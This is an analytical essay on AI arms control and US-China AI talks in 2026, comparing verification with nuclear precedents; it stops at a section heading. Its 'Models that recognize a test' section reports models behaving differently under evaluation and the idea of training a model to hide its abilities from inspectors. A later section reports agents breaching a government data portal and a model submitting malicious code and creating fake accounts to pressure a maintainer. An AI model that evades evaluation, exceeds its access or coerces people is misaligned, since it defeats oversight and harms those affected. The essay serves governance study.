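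One solution is to let inspectors test a model without revealing anything but the results. In confidential computing, the company and the inspectors both load encrypted material onto a chip, which will run only a program they have agreed on. The program might report only "pass" or "fail". A million such answers would reveal at most a million bits, far too few to reconstruct a model with a trillion eight-bit weights, which contains 8 trillion bits.

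The method already works on a small scale. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has run confidential safety evaluations in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. But Baker and colleagues expect that a capable government could hack current versions of the method. There is also a dispute over who may see the test questions. A company that sees them in advance can prepare its model to pass, while a company that doesn't see them may fear that they are designed to extract secrets.

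Military use is a more serious obstacle, because armies and intelligence agencies can use the same kinds of chips as everyone else. Even a bare record of chip use could show a rival how big a secret project was. If governments exempted military data centers, they could do the banned training there, but without an exemption, inspectors would have to enter some of their most secret buildings. This problem led Vaynman and Volpe to expect AI to fall into their "dead zone". *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack and colleagues, is generally optimistic about checking civilian development but finds severe political obstacles to verifying the use of AI in weapons.

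Wasil and colleagues expect governments to accept more transparency if they perceive greater danger. That may be true once a tolerable method of inspection exists, but fear alone did not persuade governments to accept inspection in 1946. Better technology could make inspection easier for AI than it could for nuclear weapons, since a computer can check another computer's work without anyone looking at it. The fifth condition, inspection that does not expose the inspected party's secrets, is therefore unmet today but could be met for commercial data centers.

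### Models that recognize a test

Unlike uranium, which weighs the same whether or not an inspector is watching, an AI model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The institute based this on tests of models before their release. Developers typically have one AI agent monitor another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning it writes as it plans them.

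OpenAI has found that each generation of its models is better at detecting tests, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). More capable models detect small inconsistencies, such as made-up data or an obstacle that looks planted, so a test that was realistic enough for one generation may not be for the next.

AI models can behave worse in a test than in real use, even when they often recognize the test. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with the models' behavior in similar real situations, taken from anonymized records of OpenAI's coding tool. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, the models said in their reasoning that they were being tested. They did worse in the test by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

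The models' guesses about what the test was measuring seem to explain much of the gap. When models correctly guessed that they should respect warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they guessed that they should resist malicious instructions, they succeeded only 22.8% of the time, probably because they treated the warnings as a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the tests matched real cases only approximately and that six models is a small sample. Still, their results suggest that a test can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

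These problems can arise even when the developer is honest, but a government that wanted to cheat could also train a model to hide its abilities whenever it recognized an inspection. Volkswagen did something similar with software that detected emissions tests and reduced its diesel cars' pollution while they lasted. Inspectors caught the cheating by measuring the cars' emissions on the road, and AI inspectors could study records of real use. But those records contain customers' private data and companies' secrets, so studying them would make inspection more intrusive.

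*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points to a related difference from nuclear inspection. An inspector can count centrifuges without being able to build one, but judging what an advanced AI system can do may take an inspector about as capable as the system. This could mean using one AI system to examine another. Both governments would have to trust the examiner, and they might not agree on which country's model to use.

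Limits on compute largely avoid these problems, because a model can't change the number of chips that trained it. They are easier to verify than rules about what models can do, although governments ultimately care about capability. The fourth condition, an input that inspectors can count, therefore holds for chips, but only partly for the danger that the number of chips is supposed to indicate.

### What exists and what still has to be built

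Ansari rated the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. The table below combines some of these ratings with findings from Baker and colleagues.

| Stage | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| **Available now** | Cloud companies' billing records; power meters; satellite images; intelligence work; whistleblower programs and interviews |
| **Needs engineering** | Identity checks that work across cloud companies; software that spots AI training even when someone disguises it |
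| **Needs research** | Tamper-resistant meters on chips; proof that a training run followed the rules; reliable analysis of network taps |

Some available tools work well only with honest users. Software can recognize AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to fool it. Billing records don't cover companies that run their own data centers. The EU's AI law places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but it relies on their own figures, which no independent technical system can check.

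Harack and colleagues are more hopeful, concluding that governments could verify many agreements without speculative technology, and some with existing hardware. The two assessments are compatible because they concern different commitments. It is much easier to show that a particular model passed a particular test than to show that a country has no secret training run. An early agreement could therefore cover only a few specific claims, as SALT I covered missile launchers but not warheads.

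Meters built into chips would allow more ambitious agreements. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but the counters were designed for finding faults, and a determined owner could tamper with them. Ansari thinks chips that reveal tampering, much as the IAEA's seals do, would be enough for a treaty, even if they can't prevent it. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to 4 years, and wide enough deployment another 4 years.

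Work that began now would therefore take between five and a half and eight years. If training methods tripled in efficiency every year, the job that takes 29,000 chips today would need about 70 chips after five and a half years and about five after eight. Chip meters would arrive too late to keep today's capabilities from spreading, though they could still help governments monitor the most advanced AI development at that time. Meanwhile, chip production may spread to more companies and countries, which would make it harder to put meters in every chip.

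The factory-gate sensor for the INF Treaty was ready in time because work on it had begun years before the two sides agreed. The Institute for Progress similarly recommends that the US government use its talks with China to prepare verification measures before either government has agreed to a limit.

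## The American and Chinese talks on AI in 2026

The talks that the Institute for Progress hopes to use are new. American and Chinese officials held a formal dialogue on AI in May 2024 and then none for two years, as Xiao Qian (2026) of Tsinghua University points out. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI again, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Inspection methods take years to build, but governments can change their minds sooner, so the talks are useful evidence on whether the political conditions for limiting AI are improving.

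### What the two governments agreed

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, days before Xi's state visit to Washington. Bessent wanted an "incident line" for emergencies, followed by shared protocols for threats such as uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. After the summit, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents.

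They left the details for November. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article from a social media account of Chinese state television, lists what remained. Negotiators had to define a major risk and decide which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, and what would happen if a government failed to do so.

It is unclear whether the November session took place. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported on 21 November that officials had set it for the 27th, but as of 5 December neither government appears to have announced a result or a postponement. The two governments count the sessions differently. China's commerce ministry says they held the first in September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The US administration called the November talks the inaugural ones, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important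 pathway' for global governance*, so by its count the dialogue may not have started.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. ("SI", for superintelligence, is Trump's preferred name for AI.) In the Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said only that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control".

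In November 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The understanding that Bessent described would cover far more. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that he did not say whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Such a promise would also be hard to check, because an officer who approves whatever a machine recommends is formally still making the decision.

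| Subject | What is public | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| **Regular dialogue** | Both governments announced it in September | Whether the November session met |
| **Incident channel** | Both governments announced it in September | Which incidents count, deadlines, consequences |
| **Humans in military decisions** | Bessent's account; a vaguer Chinese statement | Which decisions count, and how anyone would check |
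| **Military crisis communications** | Both governments agreed to sign a memorandum | The text, which was unfinished in early December |

### Alarm at AI agents

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In June one of its agents breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data, and the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, one of Anthropic's Claude models submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026).

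While discussing the talks with China, Bessent also brought up an attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI tools. He blamed "the OpenAI management, not a bunch of agents", according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*.

None of these incidents did harm comparable to Hiroshima. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor, and the UK institute said its test caused no harm. A closer parallel is India's nuclear test of 1974, which killed nobody but led other governments to tighten their rules. The incidents have at least reached the negotiations, since uncontrollable agents are among the first dangers Bessent wants to discuss.

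Chinese officials now name similar dangers. Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, from China's cybersecurity standards committee, covers models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that the framework calls for developers to validate safety during training but is only guidance. China's binding rules apply to companies that offer AI services to the public, and regulators can inspect those companies' training data and algorithms. Neither Chinese nor American law gives outside evaluators a right to stay in a lab while it develops a model.

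Alarm about AI has been strong enough to start talks, but neither country's leader has offered to give anything up because of it. At a forum in Hong Kong around the start of December, Xue Lan, who heads an AI governance institute at Tsinghua, said that AI had already begun to improve itself. But Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said there that development matters most, and that restrictions should target systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports both remarks. Trump said in Shenzhen that the technology was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements to watch.

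### Who expects to win

After the September summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was "leading by at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and would not slow down, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Three days later he said that he did not want to govern AI jointly with Xi, because this would make it harder for American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题*.

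Others think the lead is much smaller. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model anyone can download, trails the best closed models on the market by about three months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI put the gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity skills at six to seven months.

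The size of the gap matters a great deal when a technology improves this fast. If some useful ability of AI doubles every four months, a country three months behind would have about 60% of the leader's ability and be nearly level. A country a year behind would have only an eighth and may look beaten.

Trump and Raschka could both be right, because they may be measuring different things. Raschka compared models that people can already use, and American labs have stronger ones they have not released. The United States also has about five times China's share of the world's top AI computing power. Some Chinese developers may be keeping up partly through distillation, training a model on the outputs of another. A developer that relies on distillation could stay three months behind for years without being able to overtake.

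Trump may be repeating Truman's mistake of counting on a long lead, which made an agreement look less valuable than it was. The United States accepted limits on its missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had largely caught up. A similar change of mind about AI would probably have to begin with an American president who thought the lead was short or not worth much.

Even a short lead might not have that effect, because a government that feels a rival close behind may speed up. The second condition could also be met in a way that had no close nuclear equivalent. If the main danger is an AI system that its own developer can't control, the country that builds it first is as exposed as everyone else, and winning the race doesn't protect it. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, came close to this view in November, when he wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence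 1,000 times smarter than they are. Bessent seems to see it differently. After the Shenzhen meeting, he said that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

### Keeping AI from others, and from China

The two governments agree most clearly about non-state groups. In May Bessent said they would set up a protocol "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) described both as worried about terrorists and criminal gangs. This shared worry resembles the common interest that led the superpowers to the Non-Proliferation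 Treaty.

However, China would lose more than the United States by acting on it. Anyone, including terrorists, can download the best Chinese models, and the developers can't recall them. Keeping strong models from non-state groups would therefore require developers to stop publishing them. China's AI companies have used open models to win customers abroad, so Beijing would give up an advantage over American rivals, which mostly keep their best models closed. Neither superpower had to make a similar sacrifice in the 1960s, because neither had been publishing its bomb designs.

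The United States is meanwhile trying to keep advanced AI chips from China. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the best chip Chinese companies could buy with a license. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Trump administration announced new rules to stop Chinese companies from renting more advanced chips in data centers abroad. The Institute for Progress had forecast that by the end of 2027 such rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute, and smuggled chips another 7%, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. If Washington could fully enforce its rules, China would lose almost 40% of the advanced compute it was expected to have.

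Bessent's department leads the dialogue with China and, with the National Security Council, directed and wrote the new chip rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* reports that China's commerce ministry called the restrictions an attempt to suppress Chinese AI. So far Beijing has threatened countermeasures but not taken any, and on 24 November it extended a pause in its export curbs on gallium and other minerals.

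The third condition therefore holds for small groups but not between the two leading states, where it also failed in 1946. Chips could also have met the sixth condition, a reward for restraint. The United States could offer more of them to a country that accepted limits, as it once offered reactors to countries that accepted inspectors. But Washington kept chip controls out of the September talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Such an offer may also be losing value, because Chinese companies have ordered few H200 chips while they develop their own.

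### Pressure inside the United States

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although it would still need Trump's signature.

The most far-reaching bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). Neither ban has become law.

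A law of this kind would bind only the United States, but it could still help. President Nixon gave up biological weapons unilaterally, and a treaty followed. But he thought they had little use, and hardly anyone in Washington thinks that about AI. The elections have also strengthened politicians who want a tougher policy toward China, so the next Congress could restrict both American labs and Chinese access to chips.

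Some of the companies are asking for limits too. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI labs agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the labs would revise the limits over time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

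perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of words in a test text, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. In practice, models work with pieces of words. A model that always gives the right word a 10% chance has a perplexity of 10, and raising that chance to 12.5% lowers the perplexity to 8. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit would presumably set a minimum perplexity.

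A numerical limit would be much easier to negotiate than a promise to be careful. But Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expects a limit on perplexity to push labs toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. A lab that had reached the limit could use this method to keep making its model better at programming or hacking without improving the model's predictions of ordinary text. Kaplan objects to the measure more than to the idea of a limit, since he published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate.

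The AI companies are proposing to limit their main product, whereas the chemical companies backed a ban on weapons they no longer made. The AI companies' position is therefore more surprising, and it makes outsiders suspicious. Bessent said that the labs "can slow down anytime they want to". At the Hong Kong forum, Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that the pace should depend on scientific evidence and market conditions, not on calls from powerful people with interests at stake. But he supported safety standards and mandatory incident reports like those in civil aviation.

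A specific cause of Chinese suspicion is a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He called for outside evaluators inside AI labs and checkpoints when a model shows dangerous abilities, but also for blocking chip sales to China and restricting distillation. Zhao expects Beijing to weigh the competitive effects of such a proposal as well as its safety benefits. A Chinese reader could fairly see it the way Soviet officials saw the Baruch Plan, as a control system that preserves the American lead.

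### A channel compared with the 1963 hotline

The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis was a teletype link, and the agreement behind it dealt with equipment and cable routes. Leaders first used it in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. It limited no weapons and did not require either side to stop competing, so the superpowers could agree on it nine years before they limited their missiles. The AI channel requires similarly little, so its existence is weak evidence that the conditions for limits are improving.

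The AI channel would be harder to run than a hotline in one way. A leader uses a hotline to send a message he wants the other side to have. On the AI channel, a government would have to admit that a company at home had lost control of a system, and the government might not know this itself. Even Australia, an American ally, learned of the Medicare breach about three months late.

A closer precedent is the agreement of September 1971, which required the United States and the Soviet Union to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. Negotiators worked it out during the SALT talks, eight months before the first limits on missiles. The agreement was a first step in that the same delegations were already negotiating those limits, whereas nobody has begun such negotiations over AI.

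Notification can also replace stricter rules for a long time. Governments adopted a convention on the early notification of nuclear accidents within five months of the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. They did not adopt a treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994, and it relied on countries reviewing each other's reports rather than on inspectors.

China also might not answer a crisis call. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart, which fits Weisiger's warning that Beijing can show resolve by ignoring a crisis line. Relations between the two militaries have since improved. Officials met in Washington in early November to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai later that month to discuss dangerous encounters at sea. A memorandum on preventing accidents has been slow to arrive,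 partly because American officials disagree, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

The best argument for the channel is that it could help create the conditions for a stronger agreement. Yuyuan Tantian's article says that nobody can learn how these risks develop without a record of cases, which requires reports. Officials deciding which incidents to report would also have to agree on what counts as a serious loss of control, and a later treaty could use that definition. The IAEA's early inspections of small reactors were useful in much the same way.

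### Hope and doubt about the talks

Optimists point to the changes since 2024. Xiao sees the two countries converging on the importance of AI safety, and notes that the heads of leading labs in both now speak openly about preparing for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told AP that the working groups could make stable relations more durable than personal diplomacy does. Bessent expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could give both governments practice in describing tests that the other side would believe. Gilad Abiri (2026), writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin, wants the dialogue to also cover what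 developers must do before releasing a system.

Skeptics can point to what each side has refused. Trump rejects joint governance and what he calls "globalist regulation", although Fox News reported him saying in November that he and Xi both want regulations. China's experts and officials accept safety standards but not a slowdown. The incident channel is also less settled than the September announcements suggested. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes it as an agreement in principle to explore a mechanism whose scope and operation remain unclear.

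The skeptics have the better case for now. Concern about accidents and non-state groups has grown in both countries and may well be enough for a working channel between them. Limits on the two countries' own models would require Washington to stop expecting to win the AI race, or to stop believing that winning would keep it safe, and American policy in November suggested it had done neither. That could change quickly, since the Soviet Union agreed to admit American inspectors to its missile sites less than three years after Gorbachev took power.

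Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that the summits should be judged by whether officials can turn the leaders' agreements into working arrangements. To work, the incident channel would need at least a list of reportable incidents, a deadline and a named office in each capital. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

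## The dispute over copying nuclear institutions for AI

Sam Altman of OpenAI has been asking for an international AI inspectorate since 2023, though neither the United States nor China has proposed one. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which Altman wrote with two colleagues, called for an international authority over AI projects above a certain threshold of capability or computing power. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely companies deployed their systems. Projects below that threshold would need no licenses or audits. Companies would adopt some of the rules voluntarily, then individual countries would require them, and the international authority would come later.

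Altman raised the idea again on 19 February 2026 at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, saying that the world "urgently" needed to regulate AI and that a body like the IAEA could coordinate the work, according to AFP's *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026). The United States endorsed the summit's nonbinding declaration but still opposes formal global structures for governing AI, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

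*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) describes an "NPT+" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty rather than the International Atomic Energy Agency. A few major powers would have the most advanced AI and keep it from everyone else. These powers would also agree on norms for using it and compensate other countries, for example by letting them use the finished systems over the internet.

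| Proposal | What it borrows | Whom it would limit |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, 2023** | The IAEA's inspections and standards | All the most advanced developers, wherever they are |
| **Altman, 2026** | The IAEA's role as an international coordinator | Unclear |
| **NPT+** | The NPT's unequal bargain | Mainly countries outside the club |

OpenAI's 2023 plan would give an authority over the most advanced AI more inspection power than the IAEA has ever had. The IAEA has no right to inspect the nuclear powers' weapons programs, but the AI authority would have to inspect American and Chinese labs above all.

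Emery-Xu and colleagues designed NPT+ to avoid that problem. They reviewed arms-control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear case in which major powers accepted verifiable limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. States could give up biological weapons because they had nuclear ones, and the United States left the ABM Treaty once missile defense began to look workable. The pattern is real, but "substitute" can be read so broadly that it is hard to find a treaty that counts against the claim. Navies limited in battleships could build cruisers, and the INF Treaty left both sides with missiles on ships and aircraft. The finding is still a useful warning, because nobody has suggested what a country could use in place of frontier AI.

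### Objections based on the technology

According to CIRSD, a Belgrade think tank, the early supporters of an IAEA for AI included AI experts and industry figures, while several nuclear policy specialists advised against it.

In June 2023, Afina and Lewis objected in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that there was no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk, whereas Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons could do. They feared that talk of extinction was distracting governments from harm that AI was already doing. They preferred an international body modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses evidence.

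The UN has since created a scientific panel much like the one they wanted, and AI agents have caused incidents, though none was a catastrophe. The objection still explains why governments won't give up much for safety. It is a weaker argument against having any agency, because when the IAEA was founded in 1957, countries joined more because they wanted reactors than because they feared the bomb.

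A broader objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) presents the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get. Computer chips fit that description less well than uranium and plutonium do, because smugglers move chips, Chinese companies may learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. If weaker free models are good enough for most military and criminal purposes, controlling the best models won't prevent those uses.

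Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, thinks chips are much easier to monitor than nuclear supplies. Advanced chips depend on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and its Dutch supplier ASML, while nine countries have nuclear weapons. The two views are compatible if this concentration of chip production is temporary. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept part of the objection. They write that a treaty restricting access to chips would be difficult or impossible to build if ordinary businesses need the same chips that advanced AI requires. This is a bigger problem for NPT+, which has to keep a technology from most of the world, than for an agency that only monitors the largest developers.

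The same critics point out that one crude bomb transforms a country's position, while an old AI model does not. AI's value rises gradually with performance, so no natural threshold separates countries that have it from countries that don't. But warship tonnage had no natural threshold either, and the naval powers agreed on limits in 1922. A gradual rise in value can even help arms control, because small violations matter less. This would not hold if superintelligence gave the first country to build it a lasting advantage, a possibility that AI Frontiers mentions but treats as unproven.

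Another difference is that states developed and tightly controlled nuclear technology, whereas the private sector drives most AI research, as participants noted in a meeting that the Federation of American Scientists summarized in March 2026. Klyman and Piliero (2024) write in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that tens of firms and countries develop AI. They recommend norms of responsible behavior instead of an attempt to lock the technology down.

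Inspectors already work in private plants under the chemical weapons treaty. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that companies are easier to govern than states, because courts can fine them and because even a country that is behind in AI can regulate the companies that sell there. They also expect governments to take more control of AI once governments see how powerful it is. If they are right, private ownership is a reason to start inspections early, since a company's data center will be easier to inspect than an army's.

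Speed is the hardest of these objections to answer. Ansari cites the researcher Haydn Belfield's estimate that institutions comparable to the nuclear ones might take "years or decades" to build. The IAEA's Statute came into force about three and a half years after Eisenhower proposed the agency, and the IAEA took almost five more years to carry out its first inspection. If training methods tripled in efficiency every year, the computing needed for a given AI capability would fall about fiftyfold in the first three and a half years.

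AI violations could also happen faster than nuclear ones. The Iran deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, which left time to negotiate if it cheated. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system might take hours, minutes or even seconds. A company might, for example, switch off a safety feature that was slowing its automated research. Brundage suggests that AI auditors might keep up, but nobody knows which risks this would work for.

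Acting early also has a drawback, which Emery-Xu and colleagues explain using the Collingridge dilemma, a standard idea from technology policy. Governments that regulate early don't yet know which risks matter, but if they wait until they know, the technology may be in the hands of people who are harder to regulate. An early agency would therefore need rules that its staff could change without a new treaty.

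### Enforcement and unequal membership

An inspection agency can find a violation without being able to stop it, as Wasil illustrates with Iran, Syria and Russia. Brundage, writing during the bombing of Iran, observes that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings about Iran's nuclear program. Governments disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which inspectors could not measure. Brundage calls this the last-mile problem and expects AI to have its own version. An agency could probably track the ten largest data centers, but tracking the top thousand would be much harder.

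*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a possible penalty for countries that repeatedly break the rules, which would face export controls and lose access to a shared pool of computing power. This might work against a country that depended on the pool, but it would do little against the United States or China, which have most of the world's AI computing power.

Between those two, the penalty for cheating would have to be the same as under the missile treaties, where the other side would stop complying too. This penalty depends on timely evidence of cheating and needs no enforcement agency. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore ask how long a violation would take to discover, how long the violator would need to gain a decisive advantage, and whether other states could disrupt the project between those two points. They would also want to know how each major power would stand if the agreement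 collapsed. The Baruch Plan did badly on that last test because it would have left the Soviet Union exposed.

Because enforcement is weak and compliance varies with politics, Wasil argues that an AI agreement should aim to delay advanced AI rather than prevent it forever. The delay, perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years, would give a joint international laboratory time to learn how to build such systems safely. It is sensible to judge an agency by the delay it achieves, but even ten years is long compared with most forecasts of AI progress, and longer than the American government stayed in the Iran deal.

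The last major objection is that a nuclear-style system would create a privileged club. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* calls the nuclear version "structural domination" because the countries under inspection have little control over how the rules are enforced. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that NPT+ would probably divide the world in the same way. In a speech in New Delhi, Altman warned that centralizing AI in one company or country could lead to ruin, according to The Standard's *OpenAIs Altman says world urgently needs AI regulation*. Yet strict controls on new developers would protect the current leaders, including OpenAI.

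This kind of inequality may not prevent an agreement. Most countries joined the NPT despite resenting its double standard, because they received something in return and their neighbors gave up the bomb too. It is less clear whether an AI club could offer enough in return. Countries can already download capable models for free, so supervised access to better ones may not be worth much to them. Access over the internet is also easy to cut off, and governments that have faced American sanctions will be aware of that risk.

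According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues at the research organization RAND conclude from the Baruch Plan that an agreement that froze one leading power's advantage over the other would be much harder to get than one that favored both. They argue that the power that is behind can't be expected to see such a freeze as fair.

### Whether the conditions have to come first

The same RAND study, *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (2025), makes the main argument for waiting. Boudreaux and colleagues believe the NPT became possible only after mutual vulnerability, so they think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of "AI stability" and of what they would gain from restraint.

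In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed an AI equivalent of mutual vulnerability called "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one state tried to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt by secretly degrading its training runs or physically damaging its data centers. Knowing this, each state would hold back. A RAND researcher argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without using nuclear weapons. The threat of sabotage would also make inspection more dangerous, since rivals could use a list of every large data center to choose targets.

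The two countries remain vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons, and the political scientist James Fearon contends in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that artificial general intelligence will not change this. If he is right, the country that lost an AI race could still deter an attack. Both countries would then risk less by accepting limits, but they would also have less to fear from failing to agree.

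Emery-Xu and colleagues give nearly the opposite advice to RAND's. They think verifiable limits might be easiest to introduce before any country pulls far ahead, because a government unsure whether it will win has a reason to protect itself against losing.

Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to a government, losing is worth −100, and an agreed limit is worth 20. If p is its chance of winning, the race is worth 100p − 100(1 − p), or 200p − 100. The government prefers the limit if p is below 60%. Two governments that each put their chances at 50% would agree to the limit. If one were 80% sure of winning, it would refuse. If both were 65% sure, both would refuse, even though their real chances can't add up to more than 100%.

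Now suppose that the winner might lose control of its own AI, so that winning is worth only 10. Even a government certain of victory would then do better with the limit. Real uncertainty about who will win, or a shared belief that winning is dangerous, could therefore be enough to support limits without Cold War-style mutual vulnerability. Trump's claim that the United States leads by a year or more suggests that neither condition currently holds in Washington.

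RAND's argument also fits the missile limits of 1972 better than it fits the NPT or the IAEA, which did not limit the superpowers' arsenals. It is therefore a good reason to doubt that Washington and Beijing will soon limit their own models, but not a good reason to doubt that they could set up a weak agency.

Supporters of building institutions early see the IAEA as their best example. Roberts (2019), in *AI for Peace*, credits Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace program with preparing the way for the agency and later the NPT, and urges the United States to build a similar framework for military AI. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, accepts that the program probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons but quotes the view that it also "produced many of the most important elements" of the system that now restrains them.

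Relying on this example has two problems. First, people remember the IAEA because it became important, while the UN commission that debated the Baruch Plan left no inspectorate. Second, an early design can become difficult to change. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that institutions tend to reflect the balance of power when states create them, and that members contest them more as that balance shifts. An AI agency founded today would presumably give the United States and China a special status that other countries might later resent.

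An early agency would also need something it could measure. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* warns that without this, the agency would copy the IAEA's form but lack its foundation. Chips are the obvious place to start. An agency that only counted chips would prevent little at first, but its inspectors would gain experience.

How AI develops will affect which model suits it. Vermeer thinks a nuclear-style structure could fit AI that threatens broad harm, takes great resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain would need rules closer to those for genetic engineering, which began with scientists restraining themselves. A capability may move from the first group to the second as it gets cheaper, so a nuclear-style agency might be able to control it only for its first few years.

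### Hatz's review of 43 studies

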